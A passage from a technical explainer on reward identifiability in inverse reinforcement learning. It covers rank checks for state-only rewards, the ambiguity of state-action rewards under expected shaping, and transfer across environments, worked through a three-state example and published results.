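Corollary 3 in the paper by Cao and colleagues shows that, if some state-only reward fits the demonstrations, they determine it up to a constant if and only if the only vectors f with ΔT(a)f = 0 for every action a are constant. Here ΔT(a) is again the matrix of differences in next-state probabilities between action a and a reference action a₀.

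One direction follows from the derivation above, since φ is constant if only constant functions f qualify. For the other direction, Cao and colleagues have to show that φ cannot be constant when f varies. At a state where f is largest, the average of f over next states is no larger, so φ is at most −(1 − γ) times the maximum of f. At a state where f is smallest, φ is at least −(1 − γ) times the minimum. Because f varies, the first bound is lower than the second, so φ takes different values at the two states.

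Corollary 4 keeps decomposability but adds what the original theorem lacked. It applies in either of two cases:

- the dynamics are deterministic; or
- every state has at least as many actions with linearly independent outcome distributions as it has possible next states.

In these cases the demonstrations determine the state-only reward up to a constant if and only if the dynamics are decomposable. The second case works because it restores step 2 of the proof. If a state has three possible successors and three actions with independent distributions over them, the three averages of f can agree only if f is equal at all three successors. In the modified example, S has three possible successors but only two actions, so Corollary 4 does not apply.

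Decomposability is necessary for any number of actions. Cao and colleagues show that when it fails, there are two sets of states, S₀ and S₁, such that the agent is in S₁ at one step exactly when it was in S₀ at the previous step, and S₁ does not include every state. Adding a constant c to the reward in S₀ and subtracting c/γ in S₁, with both adjustments applied to states in both sets, then leaves behaviour unchanged. In the original example, S₀ is {S} and S₁ is {A, B}, which gives the alternative reward in the table above.

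### Running the check

Corollary 3 is a statement about the rank of a matrix, meaning the number of its rows that are linearly independent. With n states, the procedure is:

1. For each state, pick a reference action. For every other action there, write down the row T(·|s,a) − T(·|s,a₀), which has n entries.
2. Stack all the rows into one matrix M and compute its rank.
3. If the rank is n − 1, the check passes. It cannot be higher, because every row sums to zero.
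4. If the rank is lower, solve Mf = 0 and convert each solution to φ(s) = γE[f(s') | s,a₀] − f(s). These are the changes to the reward that the demonstrations cannot detect.

The number of undetermined values is n minus the rank, and one of them is always the harmless constant. States with a single action contribute no rows, so in the three-state environment only S contributes any. The last line of the table is for the same environment with a third action in S, "wait", which leaves the agent in S.

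| Actions in S | Rows of M (columns S, A, B) | Rank | Decomposable? | Reward determined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a to A, b to B | (0, −1, 1) | 1 | No | No |
| a to A, b to B or S with equal chance | (0.5, −1, 0.5) | 1 | Yes | No |
| a to A, b to B, wait in S | (0, −1, 1), (1, −1, 0) | 2 | Yes | Yes |

A self-loop in training therefore removes the ambiguity if the demonstrator can choose it, but not if it only happens occasionally when they pick b. With λ = 1, a demonstrator who can wait does so about 43% of the time under the true reward and about 94% of the time under the alternative with R(S) = 2. Under both rewards, the demonstrator picks a about six times as often as b, and this ratio is all that could be learned from the original environment.

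A second action in A that keeps the agent in A adds the row (−1, 1, 0) and, like waiting in S, raises the rank to 2. The demonstrator needs at least one state where it chooses between continuing the alternation and breaking it.

### Environments that tend to fail

Forced alternation also occurs outside the toy example. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, ran a similar check on a five-by-five grid world, where each move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell or leaves it in place. They used state-action rewards and a fixed horizon of 15 steps, which makes the reward easier to determine than in a continuing problem. The grid passed the check from every starting cell, but failed once they removed the self-transitions.

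The reason is probably the chessboard pattern. If the agent has to move at every step, it alternates between black and white cells, so adding a bonus on black cells and a matching penalty on white ones doesn't change the optimal policy. Turn-based games have the same structure because positions alternate between the two players' turns.

Adding a step counter to the state so that the reward can depend on time may make the reward much harder to recover. Every state at step 10 comes from a state at step 9, so states with different counts never share a predecessor. Each value of the counter then leaves at least one number in the reward undetermined.

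Failing to recover the reward is sometimes harmless. A starting state to which the agent never returns has no predecessor, so it is linked to no other state and its reward is undetermined. That matters only if the agent can return there in the new environment. More generally, an undetected change φ is harmless in a target environment if it satisfies the same formula there for some other f. Anyone who knows both sets of dynamics can compute the undetectable changes for each and check whether every change that is undetectable in training is also undetectable in the target. In the example, this holds when a and b swap, but not when b becomes a self-loop.

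Prior knowledge about the reward can also make it recoverable when the demonstrations alone are not enough. Shehab and colleagues built a version of their grid in which a wall forces the agent upwards along the left-hand column. The check showed that the rewards in that column were free to change. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the distances to two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station. The method is to find which undetectable changes the assumed family of rewards can represent. For three of the four landmark placements they showed, the family could represent none, so the demonstrations determined the reward exactly. For the fourth, it could represent only the addition of a constant, so the demonstrations determined the reward up to that constant.

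In the three-state example, the constant and c are both free, so knowing that R(S) = 0 isn't enough to recover the reward. A suitable constant can cancel any c at S while leaving the rewards at A and B wrong. Knowing the true reward at both S and A would determine the constant and c.

### A pass can still be too weak to use

Whether the rank is n − 1 is a yes-or-no question, but the estimates are noisy because they come from finite demonstrations. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking the singular values of the linear system, which measure how strongly it responds to changes in different directions. The smallest is always zero because the reward is determined only up to a constant. If the second smallest is tiny compared with the largest, small errors in the estimated policy become large errors in the reward.

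Suppose that the wait action in S succeeds only 1% of the time and otherwise leads to A. The rank is still 2, but the log-odds of waiting over picking a are now 0.9 × 0.01 × (V(S) − V(A)), so we have to divide them by 0.009 to recover the difference in value. After 1,600 choices split about evenly between the two actions, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.05. Dividing by 0.009 gives a standard error of 5.6 in V(S) − V(A), which leads to one of about 10.6 in R(S) − R(A), where the true difference is 1.

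Noise in the estimated dynamics causes the opposite mistake. Small random errors in the entries of a rank-1 matrix will usually make its computed rank full. An analyst should therefore compare the second-smallest singular value with the likely size of those errors, and treat any singular value below that size as zero.

The matrix also requires a list of states, which a robot with continuous joint angles does not have. Fu and colleagues say that all the environments in their experiments satisfy decomposability, but they do not show a calculation for the continuous ones. In practice, one can instead look for the known causes of failure, such as clocks, forced alternation and long stretches where the demonstrator has no real choice.

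### Do large environments pass automatically?

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that they nearly always do. They considered decomposability too restrictive and too hard to verify, and replaced it with the condition

rank(P − I) = n − 1,

where I is the identity matrix and P gives the probability of each next state when the expert chooses the actions. Since P is usually unknown, they treated it as random. Each row is a draw from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes all probability distributions over next states equally likely, and the number of states grows without limit. They also let γ approach 1.

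Under these assumptions, they proved that P − I has one singular value equal to zero and that the rest differ from 1 by at most order n^(−1/4). Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states were consistent with this. The result still held with a few obstacles added, although the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers got wider. They concluded that the reinforcement learning algorithm used in training, not the dynamics, caused the poor transfer in earlier experiments.

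The test can miss the ambiguity because P averages over the expert's actions, while the ambiguity depends on how the actions differ. The original three-state environment passes, with a rank of 2, although its reward is undetermined. So does the one-action environment of Cao and colleagues. By a standard result on Markov chains, P − I has rank n − 1 whenever there is only one group of states in which the agent can end up circulating forever, so the condition tests little more than whether the environment is connected. The proof also sets φ to zero when solving the equation for f, which assumes most of what it needs to show. Zhang and colleagues may still be right about the training algorithm, but their rank result does not show that the dynamics allow a state-only reward to be recovered.

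Random dynamics of this kind do pass the correct check. If every state has two actions with independent random outcomes, M has n random rows, which almost surely span the n − 1 available dimensions. This is consistent with the results of Fu and colleagues, who recovered a state-only reward in random environments.

But the singular values near 1 make this pass look much stronger than it is, because they come from the identity matrix, which does not appear in M. For two random actions, the largest singular value of M is about 2.8/√n, or 0.09 with 900 states. Each action scatters the agent over nearly the whole environment, so the choice between them gives little information about any particular state. Real environments are usually sparser, because an agent can reach only a few states from where it is. Sparsity makes the actions easier to tell apart, but it also allows the alternations and clocks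 that a flat Dirichlet distribution almost never produces.

### Observing the demonstrator in several environments

If the training environment fails the check, adding a second one may help even if it fails too. In the three-state example, watching the demonstrator after actions a and b swap adds nothing, because the undetectable changes to the reward are the same. A more useful second environment makes A the state with two actions, one leading to S and the other to B, with both S and B leading back to A. The undetectable changes there are those that add the same amount to the reward at S and B, while in the original environment they are those that add the same amount at A and B. A change that is undetectable in both must add the same amount at all three states, so the two environments together determine the reward up to a constant.

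Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier worked out how far this approach can go for state-only rewards. They assume a strictly optimal demonstrator, so the scale of the reward stays unknown, and they set aside the all-constant reward. They use *representational* unidentifiability for the unavoidable ambiguity, which covers multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant. The rest is *experimental* unidentifiability, which well-chosen environments can remove.

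If the experimenter can design any dynamics on a fixed set of states, their algorithm has two stages:

1. Pair up the states, and let the agent in each pair choose between staying where it is and moving to the other. Each choice shows which state has the higher reward. A knockout tournament finds the best state, and another finds the worst.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α by binary search until the agent is indifferent. If the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, the reward of the state in question is 1 − α.

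These tests can be run in many states at once within one environment, so the number of environments grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and a precision of ε. A thousand states and a precision of 0.01 would take fewer than 30 environments. In the three-state example, the tournaments would find A and B, and the search would give α = 0.5 for S, halfway between them. Both stages let the agent stay where it is, the same option that identified the reward when the demonstrator could wait in S.

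Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also studied the case where the experimenter can only choose from a given set of environments. In each round, their greedy rule picks the environment that would rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards in the worst case. They proved that this rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best strategy.

They tested the rule on ten-by-ten mazes where the experimenter could place walls but not otherwise change how the agent moved. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. When the learner saw the agent's whole policy in one maze, the largest error in any cell's reward was above 5, even for the best of 100 random mazes. After 25 mazes chosen by the greedy rule, the largest error fell to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy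 rule matched that 0.97 after 16 mazes.

These errors are for a simulated agent that always acts optimally, and a human demonstrator would be noisier. In the theory of Cao and colleagues, that noise helps because it reveals how much rewards differ. A single environment that passes the rank check can therefore determine the reward, including its scale if λ is known. Amin and Singh need more environments because each choice by a perfect agent reveals only which option is better.

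## What a state-action reward absorbs from its training environment

A state-action reward R(s,a) can represent the effort and fuel that a state-only reward leaves out, but demonstrations from a single environment leave much more of it undetermined. Every training environment leaves the same amount of ambiguity, so R(s,a) has no counterpart to the rank check for R(s). This ambiguity is also a problem for transfer, because an apparent reward for an action may be partly or wholly the value of the state the action led to during training.

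### One free number for every state

The equation behind the test for state-only rewards, solved for the reward, is

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')|s,a],

where V is the demonstrator's soft value function. The demonstrations reveal π and the dynamics, but not V. By Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues, V could be anything: replace it with any function v of the state, and the resulting reward still reproduces the observed policy.

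To see why, suppose an agent with this reward expects to collect v(s') from the next state onwards. Its Q-values are

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[v(s')|s,a] = λ log π(a|s) + v(s).

The soft value of a state is λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), which here equals v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s). The probabilities sum to 1, so the last term is zero and v satisfies the soft Bellman equation. With discounting, that equation has only one solution, so v is the true soft value function for this reward. The soft-optimal policy is exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ), which equals π(a|s).

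With n states and k actions in each, the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers to determine the reward's nk values, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state, and only one of them is the harmless constant. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* stresses that this ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is", and attributes the result to a 2002 proof by the economists Magnac and Thesmar. In their models, choices look random because of private shocks to each option's payoff rather than an entropy bonus, but both kinds of model predict the same behaviour if the shocks have a suitable distribution.

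The underlying problem is that the Q-function adds the immediate reward to the value of what follows, and behaviour depends only on differences in Q between actions in the same state. As Skalse and colleagues note, the full Q-function would determine a state-action reward uniquely, but a policy contains less information.

Here are three of the rewards that fit the three-state example with λ = 1. Under each, the demonstrator picks action a 86% of the time.

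| | v(S) | v(A) | v(B) | R(S,a) | R(S,b) | R(A) | R(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 5.54 | 5.99 | 3.99 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Shaped reward | 5.54 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Myopic reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | −1.95 | 0 | 0 |

Under the true reward, the demonstrator picks a because it leads to A, which is better than B. Under the shaped reward, A and B are equally good, and the demonstrator picks a because the action itself earns more reward. Setting v to zero everywhere gives the myopic reward, R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). This equals the demonstrator's advantage function, Q(s,a) − V(s), which some algorithms recover instead of a reward.

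### How the training dynamics get into the reward

Any two rewards that fit the same demonstrations differ by expected shaping, γE[Φ(s')|s,a] − Φ(s). Here Φ is the difference between their value functions, and the expectation uses the training dynamics. Ordinary potential shaping gives the agent γΦ(s') for the state it actually reaches, while expected shaping gives it the average of γΦ(s') over the states it would have reached in training.

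The shaped reward in the table uses the same potential as the earlier transition-based example, Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = −1 and Φ(S) = 0. During training, action a always leads to A, so the reward gives the correct policy whether it assigns the 0.9 to taking a or to arriving at A.

After a and b swap destinations, the transition-based version still rewards reaching A, but the state-action version still gives 0.9 for taking a. The agent using the state-action reward goes to B every time and earns a true return of −4.74, when 4.74 was possible. Its learned return is still 4.74, as in training, so monitoring that return would not reveal the failure.

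The myopic reward fails in the same way, but more generally. A value function of zero is consistent with it under any dynamics, so its soft-optimal policy is the demonstrator's old policy in every environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that fitting rewards of this kind with a standard IRL objective is equivalent to behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator. Maximum causal entropy IRL accounts for the future, but the myopic reward still fits.

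Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how the learner splits the demonstrator's preference of 1.8 between the action and its destination. Let x = R(S,a) − R(S,b) be the part assigned to the action. The remaining 1.8 − x belongs to the destination, and it changes sign after the swap, so the learned reward then favours a over b by

x − (1.8 − x) = 2x − 1.8.

The agent therefore makes the wrong choice whenever the learner has assigned more than half of the preference to the action.

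Penalising large rewards, a common default in machine learning, does not prevent this. Of all the rewards that fit, the one with the smallest sum of squares has R(S,a) = 0.50, R(S,b) = −0.50, R(A) = 0.45 and R(B) = −0.45. The action accounts for 0.99 of the 1.8, just over half, so the agent picks a after the swap. The action gets the larger share because its reward arrives one step earlier than the destination's and is discounted less, so a smaller number is enough to explain the same behaviour.

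### Small changes in the dynamics

If the dynamics change from T to T', an agent with the learned reward behaves as if it had the true reward plus an error of

γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T'(s'|s,a)] Φ(s')

for each state and action. After the swap, this error is 1.8 for a and −1.8 for b, which turns a true disadvantage of 1.8 for a into an advantage of 1.8. The error is zero for any action whose outcomes have not changed.

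Even a small change in the dynamics can do a lot of damage, because the demonstrations don't limit the size of Φ. Take Φ(A) = −100, Φ(B) = 100 and Φ(S) = 0. The learned reward is then −90 for taking a, 90 for taking b, 101 in A and −101 in B, and it fits the demonstrations perfectly. Now suppose a leads to B 1% of the time. Under the learned reward, b becomes better than a by 0.018, so the agent switches to b and earns a true return of −4.74 instead of 4.64. Few people would believe rewards that nearly cancel like this, and a penalty on large rewards would rule them out, but the penalty adds an assumption about which rewards are plausible that doesn't come from the demonstrations.

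### Two accounts that seem to disagree

In an appendix, Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that depend only on the state and action. S'-redistribution disappears, because it only changes how the reward varies with the next state. Potential shaping is "restricted, but not eliminated" in most environments, because γΦ(s') − Φ(s) also depends on the next state. They add that a deterministic environment allows all potential shaping, since the state and action determine the next state. Cao and colleagues find one free number per state whether or not the dynamics are random, although the restriction on potential shaping suggests that random dynamics leave a state-action reward less ambiguous.

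A slippery version of the example shows how the two fit together. Suppose that during training a reaches A 80% of the time and B otherwise, while b always reaches B. Shaping with Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1 adds 0.9 when a reaches A and −0.9 when it reaches B. No state-action reward can hold both numbers, so this shaping is not available on its own. But we can follow it with an S'-redistribution that replaces both numbers with their average:

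0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (−0.9) = 0.54.

The result is again a state-action reward, with R(S,a) = 0.54, R(S,b) = −0.9 and zero elsewhere. Action a has an advantage of 1.44 over b under this reward, as it does under the true reward, where 0.9 × (0.6 + 1) = 1.44. Shaping takes the reward out of the state-action form and redistribution brings it back, so a state-action reward can undergo both changes together, though it can't undergo either alone and keep that form.

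The main theorem by Skalse and colleagues allows for this. Under this theorem, a soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to S'-redistribution and potential shaping, which they define to include every combination of the two. Their appendix describes each kind of change correctly, but anyone who restricts the two separately and adds up what is left will undercount the free numbers. In the slippery example, shaping alone requires Φ(A) = Φ(B), which leaves two free numbers instead of three. The missing one moves reward between the action and its destination, which causes the damage when the destinations swap.

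Restricting the reward's domain to states and actions therefore helps less with transfer than it first appears. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, without such a restriction, many models of behaviour are too ambiguous to guarantee transfer after even an arbitrarily small change in the dynamics. A space of rewards in which no two differ by S'-redistribution can avoid some of these problems, but only if it contains the true reward and every reward the algorithm returns. State-action rewards form such a space, but expected shaping can still cause a failure there, as the 1% slip above shows.

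### Continuous states and actions

Cao and colleagues' theorem covers finite sets of states and actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend it to very general state and action spaces, for undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps. They prove that two rewards lead to the same soft-optimal behaviour exactly when they differ by expected shaping, ignoring differences that the demonstrator would encounter with probability zero. The proof again compares the logarithms of the two policies.

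When rewards may vary over time, the ambiguity is a function of the state for each time step. In a task of fixed length, requiring the reward to be the same at every step can remove much of this ambiguity. The general result matters particularly for neural networks, because a flexible network that takes s and a as inputs can represent E[Φ(s')|s,a] without an explicit model of the dynamics. An engineer therefore cannot rule out the problem by looking at the network's inputs.

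### When the ambiguity is harmless

As long as the dynamics and the discount stay the same, expected shaping lowers every policy's return from a state s by Φ(s), so the learned reward ranks all policies correctly, including ones the demonstrator never used. An agent can therefore use the reward to outperform the demonstrator, not just imitate it. In the three-state example, the demonstrator errs 14% of the time and earns an average true return of 3.39 from S, not counting entropy bonuses. An agent that maximises any of the fitted rewards without the bonus always picks action a and earns 4.74. Hao and colleagues likewise note that IRL can improve on simple cloning in the original environment. To define which reward to transfer once the environment changes, they must first fix a normalisation that selects one of the candidates.

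Some changes in the dynamics are also harmless. Villin and colleagues call the part of the reward that demonstrations in one environment can reveal that environment's identifiable subspace, and state that a reward learned there transfers only to environments whose identifiable subspace overlaps sufficiently with the original. Suppose A and B each now return the agent to S only half the time, and otherwise lead to A. What follows A is still the same as what follows B, so the preference for the action and the preference for its destination still add up to 1.8. Every reward that fits the demonstrations therefore gives the right policy in this environment, whereas the swap changes the sign of the preference for the destination.

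As with state-only rewards, anyone who knows both sets of dynamics can check this in advance:

1. For the training dynamics, build a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each state. The entry in row (s,a) and column s' is γT(s'|s,a), minus 1 if s' = s. Multiplying this matrix by Φ gives the expected shaping for that potential.
2. Build the same matrix for the new dynamics and place the two side by side.
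3. Compute the rank of the combined matrix. If it is n, every reward that fits the demonstrations transfers. If it is higher, some reward that fits gives a different soft-optimal policy in the new environment.

In the three-state example, the rank is 3 when A and B change in the same way and 4 when the destinations swap.

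## Making a state-action reward transfer

In an environment with n states, demonstrations leave n numbers in a state-action reward undetermined. One is a constant added to every reward, which is harmless. For the reward to transfer, the learner has to determine the other n − 1, using either demonstrations under different conditions or an assumption about what the demonstrator wants. Extra demonstrations usually take more effort, but an assumption can be wrong in ways that the training data don't show.

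### Watching the demonstrator under other conditions

Suppose we watch the demonstrator in the three-state environment, swap the destinations of a and b, and watch again. If x is R(S,a) − R(S,b) and d is R(A) − R(B), the demonstrator's preference for a over b is x + 0.9d before the swap and x − 0.9d afterwards. In the running example these are 1.8 and −1.8, so x = 0 and d = 2. The demonstrator therefore prefers A to B and is indifferent between the actions themselves, which we could not have learned from either environment alone.

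Cao and colleagues give a general condition for two environments with the same states and actions. They call the pair *value-distinguishing* if the equations

w(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) w(s') = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s'|s,a) w̃(s'), for every s and a,

hold only when w or w̃ is constant. The left side is a change to the reward that is undetectable in the first environment, and the right side is one that is undetectable in the second. By their Theorem 2, if the pair is value-distinguishing, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant, or else no single reward fits both. The second outcome is informative too, since it means that the demonstrators don't share a reward or don't behave as the model assumes.

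Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a calculation on the same combined matrix used to check whether state-action rewards transfer. Demonstrations from both environments determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1. Transfer from one environment's demonstrations alone requires a rank no higher than n, so a high rank prevents this transfer but helps identify the reward when demonstrations from both environments are available.

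The rank cannot exceed the number of state-action pairs. The three-state example has four pairs and would need a rank of 5, so two environments are never enough there. After the swap, the one remaining ambiguity that can harm transfer is the reward in S relative to A and B. It does no harm while the agent has to alternate, and a third environment in which b keeps the agent in S would resolve it. Larger problems usually have more than enough pairs. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank reached the required 35 in all 100 trials. On a grid of 100 cells, changing the share of random movement from 20% to 40% was enough to reach the required rank.

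Observing a demonstrator with a different discount can replace observing one under different dynamics. A less patient demonstrator with γ = 0.5 would prefer a by 0.5 × 2 = 1 and pick it 73% of the time, while someone who liked the action itself would still pick it 86% of the time. Rolland and colleagues prove that two discounts in one environment determine a state-action reward up to a constant exactly when the dynamics pass the rank check for state-only rewards. However, it is hard to find two people who want the same things but differ in patience by a known amount.

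A deadline has a similar effect with only one demonstrator. Nothing follows the last step, so a choice in S on that step depends on x alone. The demonstrator in the example would pick action a 50% of the time on the last step and 86% of the time on the previous visit to S. Cao and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, a long enough fixed horizon determines R(s,a) up to a constant if the agent can get from any state to any other and is not locked into a repeating cycle. The agent in the three-state example is locked into such a cycle. The result also requires that the reward function be the same at every step and that the learner know any reward given at the end.

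All of these methods assume that the demonstrator knows about the change and has adapted to it. If the demonstrator doesn't notice the swap and keeps picking action a 86% of the time, the two equations give x = 1.8 and d = 0. The learned reward would then depend only on the action and not on where it leads, which is the opposite of the demonstrator's true reward. Letting demonstrators practise in each environment before recording them is probably worthwhile.

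A learner cannot identify some parts of a reward, however many environments it observes. For example, if the weather evolves on its own, a demonstrator's enjoyment of sunshine never affects their choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that any such *exogenous* variable, whose evolution depends only on its own past, prevents full identification. This need not prevent transfer, because an agent that cannot influence the weather does not need the missing information. In a grid world with 400 states and changing wind, demonstrations under four wind distributions gave a reward that transferred to other wind distributions, and further demonstrators brought no improvement. The missing information would matter if the new environment let the agent control the exogenous variable.

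### How different the environments must be

Two environments can pass the rank test and still be too similar to be useful. Suppose that, instead of a full swap, action a leads to B 1% of the time in the second environment. The preference for a is x + 0.9d in the first environment and x + 0.891d in the second, so the learner finds d by dividing the difference between the two preferences by 0.009. With 1,600 choices in each environment, the standard error of d is about 11, while its true value is 2. With a full swap, the same number of choices gives a standard error of about 0.06.

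Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a more extreme case. The agent is rewarded for being in one of two states. In both training environments, its actions have almost no effect on where it goes, so the negative of the true reward fits the demonstrations almost perfectly, even though the rank test passes. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the good state, the learned reward encourages it to leave.

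They replace the rank test with a measure of distance. The undetectable changes in each environment form a linear subspace, like a plane through the origin, and *principal angles* measure how far one subspace tilts away from another. The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constants. The second is zero when the rank test fails and small when the environments are nearly redundant. If the demonstrator in each environment is within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

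ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where θ₂ is the second angle and η and σ depend on the problem. Halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound.

The angle is useful for comparing pairs of environments, but the bound is too loose to decide how much data to collect. For the usual entropy bonus, it contains the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)λ)), where R is the largest reward allowed. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, that factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their results cover the worst case and may be possible to improve. In their grid-world experiments, one demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the learned reward transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with the actions rearranged.

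The learner usually has to estimate the dynamics too, and small errors can make a failing pair appear to pass. Rolland and colleagues show that a pass is reliable if the second-smallest singular value of the combined matrix is greater than ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in each estimated transition matrix and k is the number of actions. With four actions and γ = 0.9, this threshold is about 2.5ε.

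Demonstrations from a single environment can be enough if the new one is very similar. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss in that case too, and their bound grows with the square of the largest principal angle and the square of the greatest distance between two allowed rewards. In the earlier 1% slip example, nothing limited the size of the rewards, so the bound doesn't limit the loss there.

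### Choosing which environments to show

Collecting demonstrations often takes far more effort than changing the environment. A laboratory can easily alter an object's friction or weight, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose which environment from a fixed list the expert should act in next.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. The features can simply mark which state and action occurred, or they can describe things such as distance and fuel use. For each environment, the method calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to a small change in each combination of weights. This is the information the environment provides, and it is zero for undetectable changes. The algorithm then has two phases:

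1. It requests demonstrations from each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the weights.
2. It then repeatedly picks the environment with the largest *information gain*, meaning the one that would reveal most about combinations of weights that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

After the first phase, an environment's information gain also limits the loss from using the current reward there, so the algorithm requests demonstrations where that reward might transfer worst. Villin and colleagues prove that the largest loss over the list shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is now the number of rounds. The rate depends on how many independent combinations of weights the environments can reveal, not on how many environments are listed. Their guarantee for cycling through the list gets worse as the list grows, even if most of the environments are redundant. For an environment outside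 the list, a further error remains if its best policy depends on something that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations cannot remove that error, so the list should cover the kinds of change expected in use.

The experiments used simulated experts. In one set, the learner saw 100 demonstrations in total across 10 random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The table gives the largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100. In the "uniform" lists, every pair of environments differed by a similar amount, while the "mixed" lists contained both similar and very different environments.

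| Method | Uniform list | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloned in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the uniform lists, most of the benefit came from using several environments rather than from choosing which ones. The choice mattered more on the mixed lists. On both kinds of list, a state-action reward learned in a single environment did worse than copying the expert's old behaviour, which supports the concern that such a reward can work poorly once the dynamics change.

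In a second experiment, the learner could choose from 100 mazes. Active choice without the first phase was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as taking turns was after 100, the fivefold saving that Villin and colleagues report. With active choice, the learner often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. If the expert wanders evenly around such a maze, the learner can infer that no reachable cell is better than another.

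The first phase slowed learning in several of these tests. Its theoretically safe length depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the budget, which was apparently too long. The method also must compute an optimal policy in every environment, and so far they have tested it only on small problems with finitely many states.

### Fixing the reward of one action in advance

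With demonstrations from only one environment, the learner can instead assume the reward for one action, called the anchor. Usually this is an action such as doing nothing, with a reward of zero in every state. If R(s,a₀) = 0, the equation for the reward becomes

0 = λ log π(a₀|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a₀) v(s').

This gives n equations for the n unknown values v(s). Their solution is

v = −(I − γT_a₀)^(−1) λ log π(a₀|·),

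where I is the identity matrix and T_a₀ contains the transition probabilities for the anchor. The matrix always has an inverse when γ is below 1. Once v is known, the equation gives the reward for every other action. If the anchor's reward is a known function g(s) instead of zero, the solution is the same with g added to −λ log π(a₀|·).

The formula takes the discounted sum of −λ log π(a₀|s) along the path the agent would follow if it always chose the anchor action, doing nothing. The log term is large in states where the demonstrator rarely chooses the anchor, because the other actions there must be much better.

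*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) uses the same idea with neural networks. The method estimates the policy first, then the Q-function for the anchor, and finally the reward. The second step is fairly easy because it amounts to evaluating an environment with only one action. The paper proves that the method recovers the true reward exactly if the anchor is correct, the policy estimate is accurate and the dynamics are known. Errors in the log-probabilities can grow by a factor of 2λ/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. An action that the demonstrator almost never chooses is therefore a poor anchor, because its log-probability is hard to estimate.

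The anchor's true reward doesn't have to be zero, but it must be the same in every state. For example, if the anchor is doing nothing and its true reward is 3 everywhere, setting it to zero lowers every learned reward by 3, which doesn't change behaviour.

The three-state example shows what happens then. Set the reward to zero for b in S and for the only action in A and in B. This is correct in S, but the true rewards in A and B are 1 and −1. The demonstrator picks b with probability 0.142, whose logarithm is −1.953, so the equations are

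v(S) = 1.953 + 0.9 v(B) and v(A) = v(B) = 0.9 v(S).

They give v(S) = 10.28 and v(A) = v(B) = 9.25. The reward for taking a in S is then

−0.153 − 0.9 × 9.25 + 10.28 = 1.8.

The learned reward is 1.8 for action a and zero for everything else. It predicts that the demonstrator picks a 86% of the time, exactly as observed. After the swap, a still has the higher reward, but it now leads to B.

Geng and colleagues show that an error in the estimated Q-function that depends only on the state adds an expected-shaping term to the reward. A false anchor causes this kind of error, so more data from the original environment would not reveal it.

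An anchor of zero also conflicts with a state-only reward. If being in A is worth 1, then doing nothing in A is also worth 1, so the anchor can be correct only if every state has the same reward. Geng and colleagues warn that their method may perform badly in this setting. Before using an anchor, it helps to ask whether the demonstrator would rather do nothing in one state than in another. A robot that is penalized for each movement and rewarded only for delivering a parcel probably would not, but a patient who is in pain in only some states clearly would.

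Geng and colleagues also applied the method to airlines deciding which of 1,770 routes to enter, with the reward for staying out anchored at zero. The five most profitable routes it found for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its largest hub, which is plausible. When Geng and colleagues raised the number of competitors in the model, most airlines became less likely to enter, but American became more likely to. They suspect that some factor missing from the data caused this. The anchor could also be wrong, because an airline that leaves a route may have to break leases or may be able to sell its equipment, so staying out need not be worth the same to every airline.

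### Which predictions survive a wrong anchor

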